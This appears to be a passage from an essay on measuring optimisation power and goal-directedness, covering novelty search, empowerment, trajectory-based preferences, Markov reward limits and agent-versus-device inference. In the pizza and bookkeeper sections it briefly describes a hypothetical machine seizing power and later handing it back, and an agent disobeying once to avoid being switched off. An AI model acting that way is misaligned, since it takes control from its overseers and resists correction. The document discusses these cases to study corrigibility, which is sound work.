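Novelty search also depends on how the researcher describes behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley recorded only a robot's distance from the goal, the search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in opposite corners could count as doing the same thing. Coarse descriptions worked better if they distinguished between distant places. With a four-by-four grid, which distinguishes only 16 behaviours, the search still succeeded but took about three times as long.

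Novelty search's advantage extends beyond one maze. In a simulation of a two-legged robot, it produced walkers that covered an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, against 2.88 metres for fitness-based search. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) reports 50 runs on each of three mazes. Fitness-based search solved the first maze every time but never solved the other two. Novelty search, however, solved the hardest maze only 14 times. In the tests reported in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search's successes fell from 49 on a medium maze to 24 on an extremely hard one. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It doesn't tend to refine a solution once it has found one, and they suggest using an ordinary fitness search to improve its most promising results.

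### From minus 4 bits to 160

Novelty search does well if we score searches by whether they reach the goal. Random selection, the baseline, solves the hard maze in one run out of ten (a rough figure, since it rests on four successes). A solution therefore scores log₂10, or 3.3 bits, and a failure scores 0. Novelty search averages 3.2 bits a run and fitness search about 0.25.

Shane Legg had raised a related objection with Yudkowsky in 2008, that the size of a target doesn't show how hard it is to hit. A tiny target is easy to hit if the surroundings slope towards it, and a larger one can be practically out of reach if the slope leads away from it. The hard maze is an example of the second kind, and a solution counts as 3.3 bits however misleading the slope is. Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty of a problem, the optimisation power exerted on it and the intelligence used are separate quantities.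 That is fair, but then the bits alone don't explain why one search succeeded and the other got stuck.

It is also odd to credit novelty search with reaching a goal that Lehman and Stanley set and that plays no part in its choices. When they remove two walls, the same algorithm rarely reaches that goal, so "it heads for the exit" predicts its behaviour poorly.

The narrowing reading lets us ignore the goal, but it gives a worse result for novelty search. Suppose we divide a maze into cells, and under the baseline the robots stop equally often in each of 4 cells, which is 2 bits of entropy. If novelty search spreads them evenly over 64 cells, which is 6 bits, it scores 2 − 6 = −4 bits.

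A fitness search that sent every robot into the same dead end would have an entropy of 0 and score +2, so the stuck search would rank higher under the narrowing reading.

Those figures are invented, but novelty search does push the entropy up. Doncieux and colleagues argue in *Novelty search* (2019) that in the long run it behaves like uniform random sampling of the possible behaviours. This is hard to achieve because the program can't pick behaviours directly. It can only alter networks, and the relation between a network and what its robot does is complicated. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) found the same tendency in experiments, where searches by fitness and by random selection kept to a smaller part of the space. The algorithm therefore produces a wide and even spread that these other searches don't.

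A defender of the definition can reply that we should judge the search by the whole set of places in its archive at the end, not by where one robot stops. A full archive is improbable, and it is what the novelty score favours.

To put a number on this, the baseline has to allow some chance of reaching the other 60 cells. Suppose each robot has a 99% chance of stopping in one of the 4 familiar cells and a 1% chance of stopping somewhere among the other 60. The baseline's entropy rises only slightly, from 2 bits to about 2.1. With 1,000 robots, the chance that at least one stops in any particular unfamiliar cell is about 15%, and the chance that they reach all 60 is roughly 0.15 to the 60th power. If we rank archives by how many cells they cover, a search that covers all 64 scores about 160 bits.

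I think this reply answers the charge that the definition excludes novelty search. "Prefers whatever is far from the archive" is a short rule that predicts which robots will reproduce, so the ordering isn't contrived to make the result look good. The method also has an underlying aim, which is to leave no gaps. On the ranking reading, it is therefore a strong optimiser with an unfamiliar preference ordering. We can also repair the narrowing reading by treating whole archives as outcomes, since a search that nearly always fills the archive has a very predictable result.

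But 160 bits may be too generous. In the maze with missing walls, robots can scatter over the empty ground and cover new cells almost without limit, so they score well on coverage even though hardly any of them learn to get through the maze. Lehman and Stanley make a similar point about the enclosed maze, where the search can continue after reaching the goal and find controllers that stop at slightly different spots, which a human observer would not find very interesting. Finer cells also make the target less probable and so raise the score, much as the twenty-digit printer did for the agent that printed 0.

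The choice of cells raises Roko's objection again. *Agent Spaces* (2021) describes novelty search as a family of methods, each with its own way of projecting agents into a space of behaviours, and notes that the result depends on the beliefs of whoever chose that space. In the maze, the space is the set of points on a floor plan, which Lehman and Stanley fixed before the search began. Novelty search finds new places in this space but never a new kind of place, so it isn't vari-optimisation.

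A system that rewrote its own description of behaviour during the search would come closer. Suppose it first distinguished robots by where they stop, and later by how smoothly they move. An observer who scored only stopping places would miss the later discoveries. An observer who scored both would need a baseline for smoothness, which could be worked out only afterwards, because nobody had thought of smoothness when the search began. So Roko was right that nobody could write down the target of such a search as a list of states. But he went too far in saying that it can't be an optimisation problem, because anyone who can compare the results can rank them well enough by the goal "find distinctions that you haven't yet drawn".

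### Two measures of an open future

Some researchers have gone further and described an intelligent system as one that tries to increase the number of available futures. This sounds like the opposite of squeezing the future into a narrow region.

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into the state of the world some steps later, as the agent's own sensors register it. Engineers call this kind of maximum a channel capacity. For an agent in state *s* that takes a sequence of *n* actions, A, and finds itself in a later state, Sₙ, it is

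$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a)}\,\big[\,H(S_n \mid s) - H(S_n \mid A, s)\,\big]$$

The first entropy measures how widely the later states spread. The second measures the spread that remains, due to chance, once we know what the agent did. We take the maximum over all the ways of assigning probabilities to the possible actions.

A robot on a tiled floor can stay put or move one tile north, south, east or west. In the open it can choose among five tiles, so its one-step empowerment is log₂5, or 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach only three tiles, which gives 1.6 bits, and in a locked cupboard it has 0. If the floor is so icy that the robot slides to a random tile whatever it does, its future is just as varied as before, but its empowerment is 0 because none of the variety depends on its actions. Programs that maximise empowerment can balance a pole on a moving cart without being given that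 goal. Calculating empowerment takes a lot of computation when there are many actions or *n* is large.

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, made a more ambitious proposal and drew on physics. Take every path that a system could follow from its present state x₀ during a period τ, and calculate the entropy of those paths. Then push the system in whichever direction makes that entropy rise fastest:

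$$S_c(x_0,\tau) = -k_B\!\int\! P(x(t)\mid x_0)\,\ln P(x(t)\mid x_0)\,\mathcal{D}x(t), \qquad F = T_c\,\nabla S_c$$

Here k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, the integral runs over paths, and T<sub>c</sub> sets the strength of the push.

In the best-known demonstration of causal entropic forces, a pendulum hangs from a pivot that can slide from side to side, and the force acts on the pivot. *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces* (Hewitt, 2013) describes the pendulum settling upside down, a position that is normally unstable but leaves it more ways to move next. Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that this kind of AI, unlike almost any other, needs no explicit goal.

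Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, denies that the theory explains the demonstration. He considers a system that moves in small steps, each made up of a predictable part and a random jolt. The predictable part adds nothing to the entropy. If the jolts are equally strong everywhere, with variance ν at each step, then for a single variable the entropy of all paths of *T* steps is

$$S(x_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\,\nu) = \frac{T}{2}\ln(2\pi e\,\nu)$$

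The starting state x₀ doesn't appear on the right-hand side. An upright pendulum and a hanging one receive the same jolts, so they have the same path entropy. Since path entropy doesn't rise in any direction, there is no force. Kappen notes that the jolts are uniform in this way in all the published examples.

Kappen also considers ways around his objection. If time is continuous, the path entropy becomes infinite, and one has to measure it relative to a reference motion, which Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify. Walls that absorb whatever hits them would make the starting state matter, but Wissner-Gross and Freer use elastic walls. If an observer could see only some of the variables, the calculation would no longer hold. This might explain two of their more elaborate examples, but Kappen does not think it explains the pendulum.

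*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which applies the idea to groups, instead treats all available future paths as equally probable. The entropy is then the logarithm of the number of paths, which can differ from one state to another. Kappen's calculation doesn't apply to this version, but anyone using it has to decide which paths count as available and which count as distinct. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, makes a milder criticism, calling the claim about maximising the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

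Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis attacked Wissner-Gross's work in The New Yorker. The science writer Philip Ball protested, then partly withdrew his objection. In *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) still found the paper interesting and sober, but had come to think that Marcus and Davis were mainly attacking claims Wissner-Gross had made elsewhere, especially in a video for his start-up, Entropica. Kappen's criticism is more serious because it concerns the equations. It shows that the stated principle, taken literally, gives no reason why the simulated pendulum should have stayed up, though it doesn't show that the pendulum fell.

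Empowerment avoids the problem because it doesn't count random jolts. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) connects the two proposals by showing that a version of causal entropic forcing is a special case of a generalised empowerment. In this version, the agent chooses the first action and ignores any later variety that it can't control. Such an agent seeks states where a small action makes a large difference. That is the better idea, since hardly anyone would call a robot intelligent for getting itself onto the slippery ice.

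### Whether open options help or hinder steering

A woman facing eight unlocked doors has a one-step empowerment of log₂8, or 3 bits. If she wants to go through a particular door and does so, her optimisation power is also 3 bits, measured against a baseline of choosing a door at random. If four of the other doors are locked, both figures fall to 2 bits. In a world without chance, with a baseline that treats all reachable states as equally likely, an agent's empowerment is the most optimisation power it can exert from its current state.

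An agent can have many options and still narrow the future, because the narrowing happens when it chooses among them. An agent with an ordinary target will often keep its options open for a while, since they are useful for many different ends.

Even balancing the pendulum counts as narrowing. If we divide its angle into 360 one-degree cells and assume, for simplicity, that each is equally likely without control, the entropy is 8.5 bits. A controller that keeps the pendulum within the top four cells reduces this to 2 bits and scores 6.5. The range of things the pendulum could do next stays wide, but only as long as the controller holds it in one place.

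Novelty search produces varied outcomes, and it also creates something very like options for later, which *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* calls evolvability. The experiments measured how many different behaviours the offspring of a single candidate could reach, and how evenly. Under novelty search, both figures rose and stayed high. This would give a researcher who later wanted a robot for some particular purpose a good population to start from.

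Keeping options open conflicts with steering when an agent has to give up options to get what it wants. An agent that ranked states only by empowerment would never go through a door that locked behind it into a smaller room, whatever the room contained. By most people's standards it would waste its chances. The definition wouldn't exclude it, because an observer could rank outcomes by the number of options left, and by that ranking the agent would do extremely well.

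That ranking still depends on how far ahead the agent looks. The tile robot might have to choose between a sealed room of nine tiles and a long corridor that leads to a hall of 100. From the middle of the room, it can reach every tile in three steps, which gives 3.2 bits of empowerment. From the middle of the corridor, it can reach only seven tiles in three steps, including the one it is on, which gives 2.8 bits. With enough steps to cross the hall, the corridor gives at least 6.6 bits and the room still gives 3.2. A robot that maximises empowerment over three steps goes into the room and stays there, while one with a long enough horizon takes the corridor, and the programmer chose the horizon in both cases.

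## An agent that cares how it acts, not how things end

So far, every score has depended on where a system ends up, whether that is a tile, a cell of a maze or a mix of throat colours. Some agents care at least as much about how they get there. Suppose a bookkeeper needs the director's signature on a page of accounts every month. She can go upstairs and ask, or trace it from an old page. The director would sign anyway and the tracing is perfect, so the finished file looks the same either way. Over ten months, she goes upstairs every time.

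If the outcome is the finished file, only one outcome is possible. Its baseline probability is 1, so she scores log₂1, or 0 bits. If the outcome is the whole trajectory, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible outcomes. Suppose that under the baseline she tosses a coin each month to decide whether to be honest, which makes all the trajectories equally likely. If we rank them by the number of honest months, her ten honest months rank above every other trajectory, and she scores 10 bits. With one forgery she would score 6.5 bits, because 11 trajectories have at least nine honest months, and with two she would score 4.2 bits.

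Comparing her with a coin flip sets a low standard. If bookkeepers generally ask for the signature 90% of the time, asking all ten times has a probability of about 35% and scores only 1.5 bits. The score depends on how rare her conduct is, so she can keep to it firmly and still score low.

Still, 0 bits looks wrong, because each month she has to notice that a shortcut exists, know which route is honest, and climb the stairs.

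### Rules, promises and rituals

A deontologist holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results, so a deontologist can't tell from the file alone whether the bookkeeper did well. Whether someone has kept a promise also depends on how the result came about. If Ann has promised to repay Bob £50 by Friday, he could be £50 better off that day because she paid him or because he found the money in the street, but she has kept her promise only if she paid him. A tea ceremony likewise depends on how the tea is drunk, since gulping it would leave the same empty bowl.

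Even chess, a stock example of steering the future, depends partly on how the player acts. A player who rearranges the pieces into checkmate while his opponent is out of the room reaches the same final board as one who gets there by legal moves, but he hasn't won the game.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that deontologists and virtue ethicists care about trajectories more than states, and that almost everybody reasons like them some of the time. One of his examples is an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. Another, which he credits to Rohin Shah, is a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through. The musician would not be satisfied if he played only the last note while falsely believing he had already played the rest.

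The past leaves traces in the final state, but those traces can be forged or lost. If a clerk outside the director's office logs every visitor, the final states differ, and the bookkeeper scores 10 bits on final states alone. But a colleague who traces every signature and then forges the log gets the same score. Similarly, the records of the thousand-year book's readers may be lost or false by the end.

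We could count every trace, down to the positions of atoms. The laws of physics seem to be reversible, so a complete enough description of the present would determine the whole past. Ngo mentions this but sets it aside because he is interested in larger scales. Counting every trace wouldn't help much anyway because, as with the student in the money pump, if every small difference counts, nobody ever returns to the same state. Ranking states then allows everything that ranking trajectories does.

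### The customer who keeps changing his pizza

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, divides preferences into those over future states and all others. An agent with preferences over future states chooses between plans by what the world will be like after they are finished, especially long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens while a plan is under way.

Byrnes borrows a money-pump example from one of Yudkowsky's essays, in which a restaurant customer keeps paying a cent to swap one kind of pizza for another and goes round in a circle. Yudkowsky treats this as self-defeating, but Byrnes points out that this assumes the customer cares which pizza he ends up with. If he instead enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, he is getting what he wants for a cent a time.

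Byrnes is mainly concerned with machines that let people switch them off. He compares two aims such a machine might have, "the humans will remain in control" and "the humans will eventually wind up in control". A machine could achieve the second by seizing power now and handing it back years later. The first aim rules out that plan, and Byrnes doubts that anyone could in practice express this aim as a ranking of distant future states. He suggests that a machine could weigh both kinds of aim, for instance how many paperclips a plan will produce and whether people stay in control throughout. People combine the two all the time and can still do things as difficult as inventing rocket engines.

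He concedes that this machine would make fewer paperclips than one that cared about nothing else. Someone who measures intelligence by end states can therefore misjudge scrupulous agents as well as overlook them. Suppose chance would produce the top-ranked result once in 1,024 tries. A liar gets it every time, while an honest agent gets it half the time and the worst outcome otherwise. Measured by end states, the liar scores 10 bits and the honest agent averages 5, even if they are equally clever and the honest agent knows exactly which lie would have worked.

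Someone who only wants to predict which of the two agents will get the result can accept those figures, much as Armstrong accepted that an idiot king outscores a brilliant peasant. But the figures are a poor guide to which agent is more intelligent.

### What a reward for each step can't express

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, falls between ranking end states and ranking whole trajectories. The program receives a reward at every step and tries to maximise the total, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward is called Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action, and perhaps the state that follows.

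A Markov reward can favour the honest bookkeeper. If the reward is 1 each month she asks for a signature and 0 each month she traces one, her total is the number of honest months. So a sum of rewards can represent the ten choices, even though a ranking of end states cannot.

The sum does allow a trade that she might refuse. Suppose forging the signature this month would save her job and let her be honest for the next nine months, while asking for it would get her dismissed. Forging gives a total of 9 and asking gives 1. An agent that maximises honest acts will forge, but an agent that doesn't forge will ask. A penalty for forgery that outweighs all possible later rewards would make the maximiser ask too in this case.

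Other tasks have no such fix. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three things a person might mean by a task: a set of acceptable policies (rules that pick an action for each state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

One example has only two states and two actions. The agent must take a different action in each state, but it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. If (1, 2) is the policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, then (1, 2) and (2, 1) are acceptable, while (1, 1) and (2, 2) are not.

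To see the difficulty in its simplest form, suppose that the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Its total reward then has one part, *f*, that depends on its action in the first state, and another, *g*, that depends on its action in the second. The value of a policy is V(*a*, *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *g*(*b*), so

$$V(1,2)+V(2,1) = f(1)+g(2)+f(2)+g(1) = V(1,1)+V(2,2)$$

The two acceptable policies have the same combined value as the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies worth more than both unacceptable ones.

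Abel and colleagues also describe an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes those four policies better than all the others, because the reward for a step can't depend on which way the agent went before. Similarly, an official might be allowed to treat the first applicant strictly or leniently but then have to treat all the others the same way. If the state also included the first move, we could reward each later move for matching it. So, as with the visitors' log, the limit depends on how much of the past the state includes.

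These examples are not rare. For each setting they tested, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. But random sets are not much like the rules people live by, so we can learn little about human tasks from the proportions.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) instead examines three classes of task that people might actually set. Modal tasks depend on what an agent could do as well as on what it does, so even a full record of events may not be enough to judge them. For example, a bookkeeper whose tracing paper was locked away for ten months leaves the same record as one who could have forged every page but didn't.

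### Every policy maximises something

The obvious repair is to rank whole trajectories and allow any ranking. The definition then covers the bookkeeper, the musician, the agent on the grid and the restaurant customer. But as Roko told Legg, it also covers everything else, which can be proved in a few lines.

Take any deterministic policy π, which now picks an action after each possible history instead of each state. Give a complete history *h* a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one that π would have picked at that point, and 0 otherwise:

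$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t = \pi(h_{<t}) \text{ for every step } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *a*<sub>t</sub> is the action at step *t*, and *h*<sub><t</sub> is everything that happened before it. An agent that follows π produces a history consistent with π whatever the environment does, so its expected utility is 1. No history has a utility above 1, so π maximises the expected value of U<sub>π</sub>, however foolish or pointless π may be.

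A single departure from π permanently reduces the utility to 0. This matters because an agent that instead received 1 for each step on which it obeyed π might do better to disobey once and avoid being switched off. Similarly, the bookkeeper might forge one signature if that made nine months of honest work possible.

Shah used a construction of this kind in 2018 to dispute the idea that a very intelligent machine must pursue goals because it would maximise expected utility. One of his examples was a robot that only twitches. Nobody would say that it wants anything, yet it perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to its actual twitches and 0 to any others. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates his case and argues against it. Her argument concerns coherence theorems and doesn't require her to deny that the function exists.

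The same trick works when we measure in bits. Suppose a random number generator makes the robot twitch left or right, and after ten twitches it ends up standing exactly as it started. Judged by end states, it scores 0 bits. But if we rank its actual sequence of twitches above the other 1,023, it scores 10 bits, the same as the bookkeeper, and a run of 1,000 twitches ranked the same way scores 1,000 bits. (We can write out any one run of the generator as if it were a deterministic policy, although the generator itself isn't one.)

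Ngo has since complained more generally that utility functions fit almost any behaviour. Knowing only that a machine maximises one therefore doesn't help us predict what it will do next.

### Keeping the bookkeeper without the robot

One way to exclude the robot is to decide beforehand which features of a trajectory may count. Suppose we allow only the number of left twitches or the number of right ones. A robot that goes left six times out of ten scores 1.4 bits, because 386 of the 1,024 possible sequences have at least six lefts. The bookkeeper, ranked by her number of honest months, still scores 10 bits. After a thousand choices she would score 1,000 bits, while the robot would average about 2.4, even if we waited until the end to decide whether left or right should count.

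It is harder to decide how strict to be. We might count only the total time an agent spends on each activity. That rule is enough for the bookkeeper, but the musician could play all the right notes in the wrong order and score as well as if he had played the song.

A longer list of features would solve this, but only if whoever writes it thinks of the right ones. People will think of honesty, promises and melodies, but they may not think of an agent that never steps on the same tile twice, or one that starts work only on prime-numbered pages. An observer whose list lacked the right feature could not tell such an agent from a twitching robot.

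Ngo runs into a similar difficulty. He concludes that the claim that powerful agents appear coherent has content only if we sort outcomes by features that people consider important and leave out features that extend over time. The standard formal arguments would then no longer apply. He would rather drop formal coherence and use Shah's term "goal-directedness", which is openly subjective. In a later note, he says he is no longer confident that his two definitions, one for states and one for trajectories, are useful, though he stands by the essay's general thrust. A list of features that people find important is an especially awkward answer to an objection about unusual minds, because it admits only those unusual rule-followers whose rules we might have guessed.

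The alternative is to allow any feature but penalise complicated preferences. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that every object maximises some utility function, but argues that the twitching robot's function takes longer to describe than the twitching itself. A patient bookkeeper's rule, "Ask every time", stays the same length whether it covers ten months or a thousand, while the robot's ranking has to list every twitch. A penalty based on description length would therefore cancel the robot's score and leave the bookkeeper with most of hers.

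A passage in the comments and replies on keith_wynroe's LessWrong page claims that a deontological policy, rewritten as a criterion over histories of the universe, would probably need a description about 2 to the power of 10<sup>80</sup> long. That might be about right for a table with an entry for every possible history, but a short rule can replace the table. For the bookkeeper, "1 if she asked every time, otherwise 0" replaces 1,024 entries with one line. Defining "asked" in terms of atoms would take a lot of space, but so would defining "signed page", which a ranking of end states needs.

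Neither repair deals with a jammed robot that always twitches left, because its rule is as simple as the bookkeeper's and anyone might have put left twitches on the list. After ten twitches, it scores 10 bits against a coin-flip baseline. That baseline is wrong because it includes right twitches, which the robot could never make. If we limit the baseline to what a system could have done, the robot's sequence has a probability of 1 and it scores 0.

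| What the observer ranks | Honest bookkeeper | Random robot, six lefts in ten | Jammed robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| End states | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Trajectories, in any order | 10 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Trajectories, by a feature chosen beforehand | 10 bits | 1.4 bits | 10 bits |
| The same, with a baseline of what the system could have done | 10 bits | 1.4 bits | 0 bits |

Only the version in the last row includes the bookkeeper without including both robots. A penalty for complicated preferences could replace the feature chosen beforehand, provided that the bookkeeper's record is long enough to outweigh the penalty on her rule. This penalty would also give the agent with the prime-numbered pages a fair chance, so it is the better choice for unusual optimisers.

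But the bookkeeper's score depends on what counts as something she "could have done". Suppose she is so honest that there was never any chance of a forgery. If the baseline takes her character into account, her ten honest months were certain from the start and she scores 0, like the jammed robot. To give her the 10 bits, an observer has to count every action she was physically able to take, including forgeries she would never have committed.

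## An optimiser whose target looks like noise

A penalty on complicated preferences does not exclude the honest bookkeeper, because her rule, "Ask every time", is short. Other targets cannot be stated briefly. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines flipping a coin 30 times and getting a random-looking string of heads and tails. He asks how anyone could know that a mind had not wanted that exact string.

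There are 2<sup>30</sup> possible strings, a little over a billion. A mind that wanted one of them above all the others and got it would score 30 bits, as the outcome pump did for thirty heads. But a random-looking string wouldn't make a bystander suspicious the way thirty heads would, because coins ordinarily produce strings like that.

### What it costs to name a target

Yudkowsky's test is whether the idea of a mind shortens a message. Suppose Ruth has to send Sam the results of the flips. She can list them, which takes 30 bits, one for each flip. Or she can tell him that a mind controls the coin and which string it wants, and he can fill in the flips. But picking out one string from 2<sup>30</sup> also takes 30 bits, and telling him about the mind takes a further *c* bits. The second message is longer by *c* bits, so a single run gives her no reason to believe in the mind.

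Now suppose the coin goes through *k* runs of 30 flips and gives the same string every time. A plain list takes 30*k* bits. The message about the mind still takes only 30 + *c*, because Ruth names the target once. Her saving in bits is

$$30k-(30+c)=30(k-1)-c$$

If *c* is 50, she loses 50 bits after one run, loses 20 after two and gains 10 after three. The value of *c* reflects how unlikely a coin-controlling mind seemed at the start, here one chance in 2<sup>50</sup>, and each bit gained doubles the odds in favour of a mind. After three identical runs, a mind is about 1,000 times as probable as a fair coin.

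A clumsy mind takes more runs to detect. If it gets each flip right 90% of the time, Ruth needs about 14 bits a run to correct its mistakes, so each run saves her about 16 bits instead of 30. She still needs 50 bits to describe the mind and 30 to describe the target, so it takes six runs for her savings to exceed that total, even if stating the success rate takes no bits. Yudkowsky calls the evidence left over, after accounting for the idea of a mind, its target and its power, an "epistemic profit".

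The number of bits needed to specify a target also depends on the observer's vocabulary. The string 110010010000111111011010101000, with 1 for heads, looks like noise, but it is the first 30 binary digits of pi. Someone with a short name for pi might need only 12 bits to specify it. If a single run of 1,000 flips followed pi, that person would save nearly 1,000 bits, minus the bits needed to describe the mind. An observer with no concept of pi would probably take the flips to be fair.

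If a mind picks a new arbitrary string as its target for every run, Ruth can't shorten her description of the flips by describing the targets instead. She needs 30 bits to specify each target, the same number she needs to record the flips themselves. The mind scores 30 bits on every run, however long it continues, and its coin looks fair throughout.

### A fact about the mind or about the observer

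So a system can have a high score that no observer could ever discover from its behaviour. The formula takes the preference ordering as given, while an observer uses message length to decide whether there are grounds for attributing one to the system. If the mind had sealed a written copy of each string in an envelope before the run, anyone who opened the envelope afterwards would have 30 bits of evidence from one run. The written copy is evidence of what goes on inside the system, and some definitions of an optimiser are based only on that.

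Without a slip, or something inside the system that serves the same purpose, it is hard to say what the mind's wanting would consist of. The randomly twitching robot also scored 10 bits on a ranking someone made up afterwards, and the mind's 30 bits are just as meaningless unless something fixes the ranking before the flips.

In 2008, Robin Hanson raised the general worry that, unless we begin with a narrow enough range of possible preferences, we might explain any behaviour as optimising some preference. He found it interesting that this causes so little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky answered that most things we find it useful to call optimisers have preferences that last longer than our repeated observations of them. He thought that initially suspecting such stability was enough even for dealing with aliens or evolution. Optimisers of the same kind also tend to have similar preferences,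 so what we learn about one person helps with the next.

In the coin example, Ruth can use the same 30 bits for many runs because the target is stable. Yudkowsky's reply therefore explains why ordinary optimisers are easy to spot, but it doesn't help us spot a mind whose target changes every time.

Beating chance isn't enough to identify an optimiser either. Yudkowsky notes that if a coin always lands heads, we can just say "it always lands heads" without adding that it wants to. A machine that replays the string from a loop of tape would explain three identical runs as well as a mind would.

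It is useful to say that something wants a result when we can predict the result but not the steps. If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict his next turn, but you know where you will end up. Similarly, suppose somebody lays out 30 coins and turns some of them over at random each night. If the same sequence of heads and tails is back every morning, we can predict more by assuming that something restores it than from any list of past moves.

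How useful it is to describe something as having goals also depends on who is predicting its behaviour. Yudkowsky allows that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of people as having goals, because it could model the regularities of their brains like the moving parts of a machine.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system does by attributing beliefs and goals to it. He contrasts it with the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics and what we know of the system's make-up, and the design stance, which uses what we know of how the system is supposed to work. Dennett thinks we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that this helps us predict what it does.

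According to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), the intentional stance roughly implies that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. If so, we haven't overlooked an optimiser when we leave out the mind with a new string for every run, because no observer-independent fact makes it one. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) is more cautious, working out what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent but leaving open whether a true agent needs something more.

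### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. Their first example is a falling stone. Newton's laws directly predict its parabolic path, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if it is colder than the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Their third example is AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without searching ahead. Described as a mechanism, it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is a very short description.

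In their terms, a device is a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, and an agent is a goal plus the assumption that the system usually picks the best action for reaching it. They give the two kinds equal odds at the start. Then they work out how probable the observed actions are under all the device rules together, M<sub>d</sub>, and under all the goals together, M<sub>g</sub>. By Bayes' rule,

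$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 10<sup>14</sup> different rules. An agent has one of only four goals, one for each balloon, and makes mistakes at some unknown rate. Converted to bits, their results give the length of the message that each description needs:

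| What the triangle does | As a device | As an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 bits | 54 bits | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26 bits | 16 bits | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 bits | 104 bits | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 bits | 66 bits | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 bits | 208 bits | Device, with probability 0.92 |

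The last row is the grid equivalent of the coin flips. A plain list of 100 moves, with four choices each time, takes 200 bits, and both descriptions are slightly longer than that. The figure of 0.92 only shows which of the two is less bad. A triangle whose goal was to make exactly those 100 moves would have got the same result.

In another test, the triangle heads for one balloon, then turns away before reaching it and goes to another. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the agent description takes 133 bits and the device description 93, so the triangle looks like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal, the agent description fell to 44 bits, which made the triangle look like an agent. Its moves were the same in both calculations, so the classification depended on whether the observer had considered agents that change goals.

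A triangle that headed straight for a bare patch of floor would match none of the four goals. This is easy to fix by counting floor tiles as possible goals. Picking one of four balloons takes 2 bits and picking one of 256 tiles takes 8, but a triangle that kept returning to the same tile would soon provide enough evidence to offset the extra 6 bits.

An observer could in principle allow every goal that a computer program can express, halving the goal's weight for each extra bit of program. The outcome then depends on how the observer treats devices. If a device can also be any program, then some devices contain a general planner, and the agent description can be shorter than the best device description by at most the length of that planner. If the observer also penalises device programs for running time, almost everything may look like an agent, because agents' planning is not penalised.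 Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising agents more to compensate, for example by counting the length of the goal twice, but they offer no principle for setting the size of this penalty.

### How well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, produce a quantity instead of a verdict:

1. Choose the decisions to explain and a goal, stated as a utility function.
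2. For every possible level of success at that goal, find the most random way of behaving that achieves it on average. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does.
3. Pick whichever of these best predicts the system's actual choices.
4. Score the goal by how much better this prediction is than uniform guessing.

In symbols, the maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π for a goal U is

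$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here π′ ranges over the behaviours from step 2, D is each decision, Pa<sub>D</sub> is the information available at that decision, and |D| is the number of options.

Suppose a mouse has cheese to its left or right, with equal probability. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because it is very unlikely to fail so consistently by accident. This mouse's optimisation power would be 0 if we ranked cheese above no cheese.

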